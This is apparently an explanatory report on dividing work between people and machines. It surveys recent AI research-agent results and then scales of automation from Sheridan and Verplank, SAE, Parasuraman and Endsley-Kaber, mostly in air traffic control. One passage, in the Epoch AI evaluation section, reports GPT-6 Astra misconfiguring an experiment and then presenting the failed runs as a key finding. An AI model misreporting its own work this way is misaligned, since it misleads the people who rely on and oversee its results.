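Mathematics now offers evidence closer to that standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI has also announced results on other long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including in geometry, cryptography and complexity. In physics, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2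 with solving two open problems.

Checking a proof is deduction, which the 1951 list already gave to machines. Finding the idea for a proof that mathematicians had missed for eighty years is different, and it is hard to justify keeping "original ideas" in the human column without a qualification.

The results are weaker when the models have to invent a useful method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models tried to discover a new technique for training AI. The test compared their attempts with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In that method, an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

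That is a real gap, but the comparison is a little unfair to the models. The early results use only one human method as the standard, and it was good enough to publish. Nobody knows how many ideas other researchers tried and dropped in the same period, and a typical researcher given the same assignment might also fall well short of that standard.

One explanation for the uneven record is that some work is much easier to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this distinction for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. Agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but much research work has no such test. This fits the part of Reason's paradox that still holds, which is that machines improve fastest where someone can score the result. Whether a task involves induction or deduction may matter less.

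OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures by kind of work for the company's own researchers' use of coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to the agents, so some of the rise could come from people getting better at choosing tasks to hand over.

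The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded an estimated 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. The first figure fits the 1951 psychologists' view that machines should do the monitoring. The second would probably have surprised them, since writing code looks like the logical, rule-bound work they gave to machines. A designer could not have predicted either figure from the eleven general abilities alone.

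These rates also do not show how often a person would have succeeded at the same tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

It can make sense to let a machine try a task first even when a person is better at it. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour. If the researcher always lets the agent try first and does the task by hand when it fails, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours of the researcher's time. With a 25% success rate, the researcher still saves time as long as the check takes less than 45 minutes. This calculation assumes that the researcher can reliably tell a good result from a bad one, which isn't trivial, and it ignores the price of the agent, which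 can be substantial. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

Telling good results from bad ones takes judgement, and the models look weakest here. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues stress that a person would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work.

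In one of the failures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would probably suspect the setup first, which is close to what the 1951 psychologists meant by judgement.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

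These tests are good evidence that human judgement was still worth paying for at Epoch in late 2026, but weaker evidence of how much of the group's work still needs it, because Epoch had already removed the chart-making task when a model became good enough at it. If the group keeps removing tasks this way, models will keep failing most of the remaining ones, however many they learn to do.

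## The ten-level scale of 1978 and its successors

A rule that assigns each function to either a person or a machine does not cover decisions they share, as when a computer proposes a detour for an aircraft and the controller accepts it. The best-known description of such cases is a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while studying how to get work done on the sea floor without sending people there, and described it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

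### The undersea problem

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) introduces the case for teleoperators with the example of a hydrogen bomb lost off the coast of Spain in 1966. Searchers found the bomb on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while marking the spot. Once free, Alvin kept its distance while a remotely controlled vehicle made the attachments and raised the bomb.

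Deep water was also expensive and dangerous for people. Brooks and Sheridan estimated that for a welding job deeper than about 40 metres, an unmanned vehicle cost less per hour on the bottom than a diver or a crewed submersible. But divers worked about four times as fast on average, so the vehicle saved money on the whole job only where a diver cost more than four times as much per hour.

To steer the vehicle by hand from the surface, the operator needed a good picture and a working link, but cameras show little in muddy water, and links fail. Brooks and Sheridan wanted a vehicle that could continue a simple task, stop, or come back up by itself when the picture or link failed. Sheridan and a colleague, Ferrell, had proposed a similar arrangement in 1967 for machines in deep space, where signals arrive late.

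A robot that did the whole job unaided would have avoided these problems, but Sheridan and Verplank wrote that they had no such robot and did not understand how to build one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) traces the proposals for supervisory control and automation by levels to this difficulty. Automating by levels was meant to give designers some of the benefits of an autonomous machine before anyone knew how to make one.

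### Sharing control and trading it

Sheridan and Verplank described two ways for a person and a computer to work together. The person and computer share control when both work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task over to the other.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives everyday examples of shared control. Power steering adds to the driver's strength, and a lane-keeping system turns the wheel slightly to reduce the driver's workload. A driver can also steer while the car controls its speed. Pilots trade control when they hand navigation to the automation for the cruise and take some of it back before landing.

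Brooks built a system named SUPERMAN, under Sheridan's supervision, to try out trading. It had a mechanical arm, a computer and a panel of buttons for commands. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved the arm's hand onto the nut and pressed a button. The computer then ran a short program:

1. Grip the nut and give it half a turn.
2. Pull back.
3. If the pull meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the bolt, so let go, turn the hand back and start again.
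4. If it meets less, the nut is free, so return control to the operator.

The computer measured each movement from the hand's starting position, so the same program worked on a nut at any angle.

The operator could interrupt the program by pressing a stop button or pulling on the controls. In one mode the controls were a second arm, which the working arm normally copied. The second arm stayed still while the computer moved the working arm, so the two were in different positions when the operator took over. The operator had to correct this mismatch before working normally again. Brooks and Sheridan gave this changeover its own state in the software.

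Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared SUPERMAN with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, which included fetching a tool, removing a nut and digging with a shovel. Supervisory control improved performance over three of the four. The fourth, a pair of linked arms that let the operator feel the forces on the working arm, was slightly faster than supervisory control, but operators made more errors with it. Only seven people took part, one of them Brooks, so the exact differences don't deserve much weight. The trials did not include signal delay or degraded sensors, the conditions in which Brooks and Sheridan expected supervisory control to help most.

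Engineers still disagree about when to share control and when to trade it. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debated the question in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. One argued for sharing, with driver and computer both applying force to the steering wheel, and another argued for trading. They eventually agreed that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones.

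### The ten levels

The 1978 scale applies to "a single elemental decisive step", in the words of its title, such as choosing a manoeuvre for the two airliners. The middle column below paraphrases the short version of the scale that most people cite, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does | The two airliners |
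|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller thinks of a manoeuvre and tells a pilot |
| 2 | Offers every option | The computer lists all the manoeuvres that would work |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists two descents and a detour |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests the detour |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the detour to the pilot when the controller clicks "accept" |
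| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It sends the detour after 30 seconds unless the controller cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the detour at once and shows the controller |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | It sends the detour, and the controller can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It sends the detour and mentions it only if its rules class the case as unusual |
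| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends the detour without reference to the controller |

A control room where the computer only gives alerts is at level 1 for this step, even though the computer has already detected the aircraft and predicted the conflict. Advising covers levels 2 to 4. Delegating starts at level 6 if the controller can object before the instruction goes out, and at level 7 if not. Parasuraman and colleagues accounted for the earlier steps by giving each stage of the work its own level.

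### What the short version left out

Sheridan had shortened the scale by 1992, in a form that Inagaki reproduces. The original was a table three pages long, and the changes are not only cuts. At five of the ten levels, the meaning is noticeably different:

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point where the computer carries it out | The person takes every decision and action |
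| 3 | The computer helps find options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one |
| 6 | The computer gives the person plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a restricted time to veto |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

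A computer that suggests a single manoeuvre is therefore at level 3 in one version and level 4 in the other. The change at level 6 matters more in practice, because a controller with plenty of time to stop a detour can check it against other traffic, while one with a restricted time may only have time to glance at it. Level 1 in the 1978 version also fits undersea work, where a person who makes every decision still needs a machine on the sea floor to carry it out.

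The larger loss was the table's column of human actions. According to Johnson and colleagues, the 1978 version described each level and listed the person's actions and the computer's actions in separate columns, with arrows between them. It divided a decision into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. At the middle levels, for example, the person requests options, which prompts the computer to get them. Another arrow leads from the person approving an action to the computer starting it.

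Every line of the short version is about the computer, so readers have to infer what the person is supposed to be doing, and can easily neglect to. The short version also omits the arrows, which makes it harder to see that each party is waiting for something from the other.

Johnson and colleagues found faults in the long version too. At level 6, the person has to watch the computer closely enough to stop it in time, but the table has no function for stopping. Only the person can request options, and only the computer can report. This makes sense for an operator who decides to remove a nut, but less so for air traffic control, because there the computer usually detects the conflict first and starts the process by raising an alert.

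Most later users also stopped restricting the scale to a single step. In SUPERMAN's nut program, the operator decides which nut to remove, at level 1. The computer then decides after each half-turn whether the nut is free, without asking the operator or reporting its answer, which puts that step at level 8 or above. So the system as a whole has no level. Johnson and colleagues similarly write that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if an engineer defines its task narrowly enough. In the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, people called the driverless cars fully autonomous because they could find their way around a course, though they might have been far from able to go to a shop and fetch groceries.

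### One number for three variables

The ten levels vary along several dimensions rather than one. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer presents to the person. Levels 5 and 6 differ in who authorises the action. At level 5 the computer needs the person's approval to act, and by level 6 the person can only veto the action. At levels 7 to 9, the computer always acts alone, and the levels differ only in whether it tells the person.

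A designer can set these separately. The computer might offer no options, all of them, a few or one. The person might send the instruction, approve it, have a veto or have no say. The computer might report always, on request, at its own discretion or never. That makes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 combinations. Some make no sense, but others are sensible and have no number on the scale. For example, the computer could show the controller three manoeuvres and send the top one if the controller hasn't picked another within a minute. Sheridan and Verplank mentioned in a footnote to their table that other variations were possible.

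A single level cannot record both whether a system gives the pilot time to act and when it informs the pilot. The textbook chapter *Automation* discusses systems that stop an aircraft flying into the ground. It places a system that can take over from an unresponsive pilot anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on these two factors.

Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 because it gives pilots one instruction, which they can disregard if they are sure it is wrong. A car's navigation system that proposes a single route is also at level 4. The level describes what the equipment lets the person do, not what the rules require. Pilots are supposed to begin the TCAS manoeuvre within five seconds, while a driver can ignore the route for no reason.

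Designers may not need all ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the scale to 36 papers on data-analysis software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. The systems fell into only five of the ten levels, and 20 of the papers described programs that offer the user a few options. The highest level any system reached was 7, at which the program acts by itself and then informs the user. Errors in data analysis tend to do less harm than errors in factories or aircraft, so these findings may not hold there.

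The numbers also give only the order of the levels, since nobody has measured the distances between them. You could relabel them 1, 2, 5, 9, 40 and so on without losing any information, so it is meaningless to call level 8 twice as automated as level 4. Averages don't work either. A system that spends half its time at level 2 and half at level 10 averages 6, but its operator never gets the veto that defines level 6.

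The order of the levels is also open to doubt. Suppose a level 6 system gives the controller five seconds to veto the detour. A level 7 system sends the detour immediately and informs the controller, who still has six minutes to give the pilot a different instruction and so has a better chance of changing the outcome. Johnson and colleagues also doubt the order of the lower levels, because a computer that filters the options may have more influence than the person who picks one. How much of the selecting each party does can also vary greatly within a level.

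Sheridan (2000) remarked in *Function allocation* that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues suggest this happened because researchers had stretched a description of one decisive step to cover the whole activity of teams of people and machines. Sheridan had some part in this, since he also co-wrote in 2000 the short version that most of these researchers cite.

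### Levels of driving automation

Later scales often put the human half back by defining each level by what the person has to do. The most familiar is J3016, a standard for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering organisation. It first appeared in 2014, and SAE revised it with the International Organization for Standardization in April 2021. The 2021 edition has six levels:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must take over if something goes wrong |
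|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

From level 1 to level 4, the system works only in the conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways in good weather. A level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a competent human driver could. Level 1 is the form of sharing in which the driver and the system each do part of the job. Level 3 depends on trading, because the car returns control to the driver when it reaches its limits.

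The car steers itself at both level 2 and level 3, so an observer might not be able to tell them apart. At level 2, the driver must supervise the whole time and react to anything the system misses, while at level 3 the driver may stop watching but must stay ready to respond to a request to take over. The Sheridan–Verplank scale would not distinguish the two, because in both cases the computer steers without asking first and the driver can override it.

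The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the system is meant to do, not by measuring what it can do. A car that could drive for an hour without supervision is still at level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise. J3016 also warns against reading the numbers as a ranking, because a level 4 system is not necessarily better or more sophisticated than a level 2 one. For example, a level 4 shuttle might only circle a car park at walking pace.

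### Scales for AI agents

An AI agent can work through a long task by itself, so its developers have to decide when it should stop and involve the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role this leaves for the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (Their "operator" is only the most hands-on of the people the word usually covers.)

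If the task is to fix a bug in a program, a user acting as operator does most of the work and calls on the agent for particular pieces. A collaborator and the agent both plan and edit, and either can take over what the other was doing. The agent leads when the user is a consultant, but it asks for the user's knowledge and preferences, such as how the program should behave in an unusual case. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky, such as deleting data. An observer can read the agent's records and press an emergency stop.

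The collaborator role has no counterpart among the ten levels, because in Sheridan and Verplank's table the human and the computer pass a decision back and forth in a fixed order. The approver role resembles level 5 but mixes levels, since the agent needs permission for risky steps and takes routine ones alone. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which steps are risky.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission at every step or let a poor one run unattended. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Such a certificate could describe how the agent behaves, but it could not guarantee that users perform their role, because an approver who clicks "yes" without reading is in practice an observer.

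Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers which role they would want. Higher numbers on their Human Agency Scale mean more human involvement, the reverse of the other scales. At H1, the AI does the task alone. At H2, it needs a little human input at a few key points. H3 is an equal partnership in which the two together do better than either alone. At H4, the AI needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

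In early 2025 they surveyed 1,500 US workers from 104 occupations about 844 tasks, taken from a government database of what each job involves. The workers rated tasks from their own occupations, and 52 AI experts separately judged what the technology could do. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on balance favoured having an AI agent automate the work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the level workers most often wanted was H3. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

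The gap is informative about what people want from their jobs, but the workers gave a preference while the experts gave a technical judgement, which will have aged much more quickly in a field moving this fast. The definition of H3 also assumes that an equal partnership outperforms the AI working alone. A worker can want such a partnership without knowing whether that is true, and a survey can't settle it.

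### High automation with high human control

All these scales assume that human control and automation lie on a single line, so that more of one means less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) rejects this assumption and proposes two separate dimensions, each running from low to high, so that a system can have a lot of both.

An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano has low automation and high human control, which people prefer. A mousetrap has little of either. One of Shneiderman's examples of high automation with high human control is a surgical robot. The robot does a great deal, and the surgeon can make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs than with a scalpel alone.

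Shneiderman blames the single line for leading designers to treat full autonomy as the goal, and quotes a 2012 report of the US Defense Science Board that called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a basis for a development roadmap. He also criticises SAE for adopting the same trade-off. He reproduces a summary of the driving levels from the 2014 edition, taken from another writer. It describes the level 2 driver as having hands off the wheel and foot off the pedal, but omits that this driver must watch the road. This omission, much like the loss from the 1978 table, makes J3016 look more like a simple trade-off than it is.

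Sheridan and Verplank were describing one step and Shneiderman is describing a whole job, so they disagree less than it first appears. The trade-off is real for a single step, because if the computer chooses the detour and sends it without asking, the controller has not decided that step. Over a whole job, giving up some steps can increase a person's control over what matters to them. SUPERMAN's operators gave up control of each half-turn and got the nut off. Similarly, a controller could tell the computer to keep one crew away from a storm and to prefer detours to descents, then let it choose and send every manoeuvre. That controller might shape the traffic more than one who approves each suggestion with a click.

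Shneiderman's dimensions have no units, so two designers could place the same system in different corners and have no way to resolve the disagreement. The dimensions are more useful for noticing possibilities that a single scale leaves out. He warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, and notes that equipment on some aircraft prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects the ground. The ten levels include a veto only for the person, but here the machine has one, as it would in the equipment that Fitts and colleagues wanted for air traffic control in 1951.

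## Levels for each of four stages, from information to action

On the ten-level scale, a control room with automatic conflict alerts and one with only a radio are both at level 1 if the controller thinks of the manoeuvre. Parasuraman and colleagues found the scale too narrow for this reason, so they gave each of four stages its own level. The stages come from a simplified account of how people handle a situation, in which a person senses something, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. A machine can take over part or all of any stage.

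### The four stages

Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. At a low level of automation, the machine only moves the sensors, as when a radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern. At a moderate level, it also organises the incoming data, for example by listing aircraft in order of priority or highlighting a possible problem. Filtering is a higher level, because the machine selects which items the operator sees. A controller can notice that the computer has highlighted the wrong aircraft because the others are still on the screen, but it is much harder to notice one that has been filtered out.

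Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. At a low level, the machine makes predictions, as when a cockpit display shows the future course of a nearby aircraft. At a higher level, it combines several variables into a single value or picture. For example, some controllers have a display for converging runways, so they don't have to project one aircraft's approach path onto another's in their heads. For the two airliners, prediction would draw two lines on the screen, and integration would reduce them to one number, the 1.4 miles by which the aircraft will miss each other.

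Decision selection is choosing among possible actions, and the ten levels apply to this stage. Parasuraman and colleagues compare two systems meant to stop aircraft flying into the ground. A ground-proximity warning system recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore, so it is at level 4. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft takes control if the pilot does not act, and they put it at level 7.

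Action implementation is carrying out the choice, and automating it replaces the operator's hand or voice. For example, when an aircraft is about to leave a controller's sector, the controller alone decides to hand it to the next controller, then presses a single key to make the transfer, which is otherwise automatic.

The 2000 paper has numbered levels only for the decision stage and gives examples from low to high automation for the other three. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* describes a later project in SESAR, the European air traffic programme, that defined separate levels for each stage.

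### Two versions of the conflict system

A system can have a different level of automation at each of the four stages. One of the paper's examples is THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. It is highly automated in acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but a person keeps control of carrying out the decision.

Here are the profiles of two imaginary systems for handling the converging airliners:

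| Stage | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Moderate: shows all traffic and highlights the two airliners | High: hides traffic it classes as irrelevant |
| Information analysis | Low: draws the two predicted paths | High: combines distance, speed and time into one urgency score |
| Decision selection | Level 4: suggests one manoeuvre | Level 3: offers three |
| Action implementation | Low: the controller speaks to the pilot | High: one click sends the instruction |

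Version A is more automated on the ten-level scale, though version B automates more of the work at each of the other stages. Suppose a third aircraft is flying at 34,000 feet beneath the eastbound airliner, and the computer has wrongly classed it as irrelevant. Either version might propose that the eastbound airliner descend. A controller using version A can see the third aircraft and refuse, whereas a controller using version B has three options and no sign that one of them is dangerous.

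*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes the same kind of influence in research teams that include AI, where one party may control which evidence the others see.

### Decisions need values

Parasuraman and colleagues give a reason, besides their order, for separating analysis from decision. Unlike a machine that only makes an inference, a machine that selects a decision has to assume, explicitly or implicitly, how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

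Suppose a computer estimates that two other aircraft have a 10% chance of coming closer than 5 miles. That is an inference, and it can be right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of detours. To decide whether to send a detour, the computer also needs the cost of the detour, *C*, and the cost of losing separation, *L*. If the detour always works and nothing else matters, it is worth sending when the probability *p* satisfies

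*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If losing separation is five times as bad as a detour, the threshold is 20%, and the computer should leave the aircraft alone. With the same prediction, it should send the detour if losing separation is a thousand times as bad, because the threshold is then 0.1%.

The values may be hard to find in the software. A programmer might write a rule that sends a detour whenever the probability of a loss of separation exceeds 1%. The rule doesn't state how bad either outcome is, but under the same assumptions it treats a loss of separation as exactly 100 times as bad as a detour, and perhaps nobody considered whether that ratio was right.

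The contrast is less clear in the equipment controllers actually use. A conflict alert belongs to the analysis stage, but it either sounds or stays silent, so someone has to set a threshold. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one gives the controller a later warning or none. Setting it requires judging which is worse. Similarly, someone must decide how relevant an aircraft has to be before a filter shows it.

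A display could avoid this by showing the 10% itself. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists such graded confidence estimates among the features of highly automated information. So the paper's point holds for bare probabilities, but much of the first two stages already depends on somebody's values.

### Choosing a stage and a level

The 2000 paper turns the model into a design procedure:

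1. Choose which of the four stages to automate.
2. Choose a level for each.
3. Check the effect on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, overreliance on the machine and loss of skill. Change the level if necessary.
4. Check how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost. Change the level again if necessary.
5. Repeat until the design passes both sets of checks.

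Designers might first consider level 6 for the two airliners, with a 30-second veto. At step 3, they may find that controllers busy with other traffic let most detours through without checking them. The designers might then fall back to level 4. At step 4, they may find that the computer often suggests detours into storms because its weather data is poor. They could then drop to level 3, or improve the data and start again.

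In the paper, step 3 can set limits before the final choice. If earlier research shows that performance improves at level 4 but gets worse above level 6, the designers start with a range of 4 to 6 and use the other checks to choose within it. This requires research that applies to the system in question.

Step 4 requires a reliability figure, which is difficult to get. Engineers often estimate it with a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backward to its possible causes. In the National Research Council's example, a controller loses the use of radar if the antennas, the computers, the displays or the controller's own attention fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in some period, the total chance is about 4 in 1,000. If a backup computer has the same chance of failing as the main one, and they fail independently, both fail in only one in a million such periods.

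That calculation assumes the two computers fail independently, but one cut cable could stop both. A builder's digger once cut the power supply to the radar centre that handles approaches to New York. In its report, the council doubts that any analyst would have predicted the accident and warns against trusting an overall figure such as 0.997. It is more optimistic about using fault trees to find where human error matters. Analysts can double or halve the assumed rate of human error and see whether the chance of failure changes much, without knowing the true rate.

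Parasuraman and colleagues write that the model, combined with these checks, can provide principled guidelines for design, and that it does not prescribe what should be automated. These statements are compatible, since designers can use a guideline to decide what to examine and still reach their own conclusions. But the paper's abstract goes further and offers "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated".

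Suppose tests show that level 6 cuts controllers' workload by a fifth but makes them slower to notice a bad manoeuvre. The procedure tells the designers to measure both effects, but not how to weigh one against the other. By the paper's own argument, a decision requires assumptions about costs and values, and choosing a level of automation is a decision. Two competent teams could therefore make identical measurements and choose different levels. They would at least know what they disagreed about, which they would not learn by giving each function to the better performer.

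### Upper limits for air traffic control

The paper does make recommendations for air traffic control, and they are similar to those in the National Research Council's 1998 report. All the paper's authors had served on the panel that wrote that report. Designers can automate the acquisition and analysis of information to a high level if the equipment is reliable, and can do the same for decisions where little is at stake. For decisions with more uncertainty and risk, the National Research Council recommends going no further than level 4, at which the machine suggests a preferred action.

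Handing an aircraft to the next controller is a low-risk decision because its consequences are easy to predict. Instructing a pilot is riskier because the pilot may misunderstand or be unable to comply. By this standard, the computer may suggest the detour for the northbound airliner but should not send it without the controller's approval.

For the action stage, the panel also advises that when the computer suggests only one or a few manoeuvres, the controller should carry out the chosen one by hand or voice. This is slower than clicking "accept", but a controller who has to speak an instruction will probably read it first. For the same reason, the panel wants pilots to choose to load instructions into the flight computer, instead of having the ground system load them automatically.

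Fitts and colleagues worried in 1951 that an operator who has to take over from a failed machine will have lost track of the situation and be out of practice. The case for limiting risky decisions to a moderate level of automation rests on the same worry. A higher level could improve routine performance but make the rare failures much worse.

The National Research Council describes the danger in terms of the margin between the time available and the time the controller needs to recover. Automation can reduce this margin in two ways. It lets more aircraft into the same airspace, which leaves less time before two of them meet, and it leaves the controller less prepared, which slows recovery. If six minutes are available and the controller needs two, the margin is four minutes. If denser traffic cuts the available time to three minutes and lack of practice raises the time needed to four, the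 controller is a minute too late.

This argument applies only if someone is expected to take over. Parasuraman and colleagues accept high automation of risky decisions when nobody has to intervene or nobody could intervene in time. Their example is a nuclear reactor that lowers its control rods and shuts itself down when it detects certain serious faults. The panel treats level 4 as a default limit, which designers can argue for exceeding if they have good evidence that they can prevent the loss of awareness and skill and provide a way to recover.

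European planners intend to exceed this limit. The automation roadmap in an appendix to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* sets a target for 2035 that stays within it, because the controller keeps the final say. By 2045, the SESAR Joint Undertaking wants certain phases of flight to run autonomously under human supervision, with the system suggesting a return to more human control when it nears the limits of what it can handle. The controller would then get the difficult situations after a long spell of watching easy ones, so much would depend on how early the warning came.

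Maastricht's plan might avoid some of this. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) contrasts two strategies. Designers can raise the level of automation function by function for every flight, or they can automate simple flights completely and leave complex ones to the controller. Maastricht is taking the second approach, and EUROCONTROL gives night traffic as an example of when its system might act alone. Controllers would keep practising on the flights that need the most skill.

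Dividing the work by flight fits the idea behind the limit fairly well, because risk depends on both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A collision between two simple flights would be as bad as one between complex flights, but the computer should be less likely to cause it. In de Rooij's experiments, professional controllers reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights.

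However, they judged complexity mostly by how a flight might interact with others. If the computer handles the eastbound airliner and the controller handles the northbound one, a conflict between the two aircraft involves both the computer and the controller. De Rooij concluded that to reduce such mixed conflicts, the computer should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and know the same agreements between control centres.

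### Where one stage ends and the next begins

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a structure that would be useful in practice rather than a theory of the mind. They concede that their four stages grossly simplify human thinking. In most tasks the stages overlap in time, and people move back and forth between perceiving and acting.

De Rooij's work supports the concession. He drew flowcharts of how controllers detect and resolve conflicts, then tried to measure which routes through them demanded the most thought. This was difficult because the controllers often took shortcuts and did several steps at once. An experienced controller may recognise a traffic pattern and know the solution without a separate step of analysis.

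A machine can have cleaner boundaries between stages, since engineers can build a radar tracker and a conflict predictor as separate programs, but experts may still disagree about which stage a program belongs to. The 1998 panel used three scales, combining acquisition and analysis. It treated highlighting as a mild form of filtering, while the 2000 paper separates the two because only filtering may hide the original data. Either classification is acceptable, but a designer comparing the profiles of two systems has to know which one the analyst used.

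The boundary between decision and action is more of a problem because, from level 5 upward on the decision scale, the computer also carries out the decision. A system therefore cannot combine level 7 for decisions with manual action, so the levels for the four stages are not fully independent.

The National Research Council had noticed this and applied its separate scale for action only at the lower levels of decision automation. The difficulty also arises with THAAD. If a person has complete control over carrying out the decision, then strictly the system is at level 4 or below, but Parasuraman and colleagues describe its decision automation as relatively high. They presumably mean that the computer does most of the choosing, which is worth recording but is not something the ten levels measure.

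### Endsley and Kaber's alternative

Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the same work differently, in a taxonomy with ten levels. They wanted intermediate levels that would keep the operator involved, because the usual approach assigned each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. They tested the taxonomy on a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

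Their four functions are monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At each level, every function belongs to the person, the computer or both. This is the full scheme, as Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, set it out:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
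|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
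| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber count both detecting the two airliners and predicting their conflict as monitoring, whereas the 2000 model separates them. But they separate listing manoeuvres from choosing one, which are a single stage in the 2000 model. This lets them distinguish a controller who can add a manoeuvre to the computer's list (level 5) from one who must choose from the computer's list (level 7). Both could be level 3 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale.

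The level numbers are a poor guide to how much the person does. From level 6 to level 7, the person stops helping to generate options but regains sole charge of selecting one. At level 8, the person helps generate options again, but the computer makes the selection. Level 7 is therefore more automated than level 8 in generating options and less automated in selecting them.

The scheme's table also covers only ten of the 81 combinations possible with four functions and three possible performers for each. One missing combination is alerting, in which the computer helps with monitoring and the person does everything else. In the table, the person implements the action alone only at level 1, where the person also monitors alone. The four-stage model easily describes alerting as high automation of information with little or no automation of decision and action.

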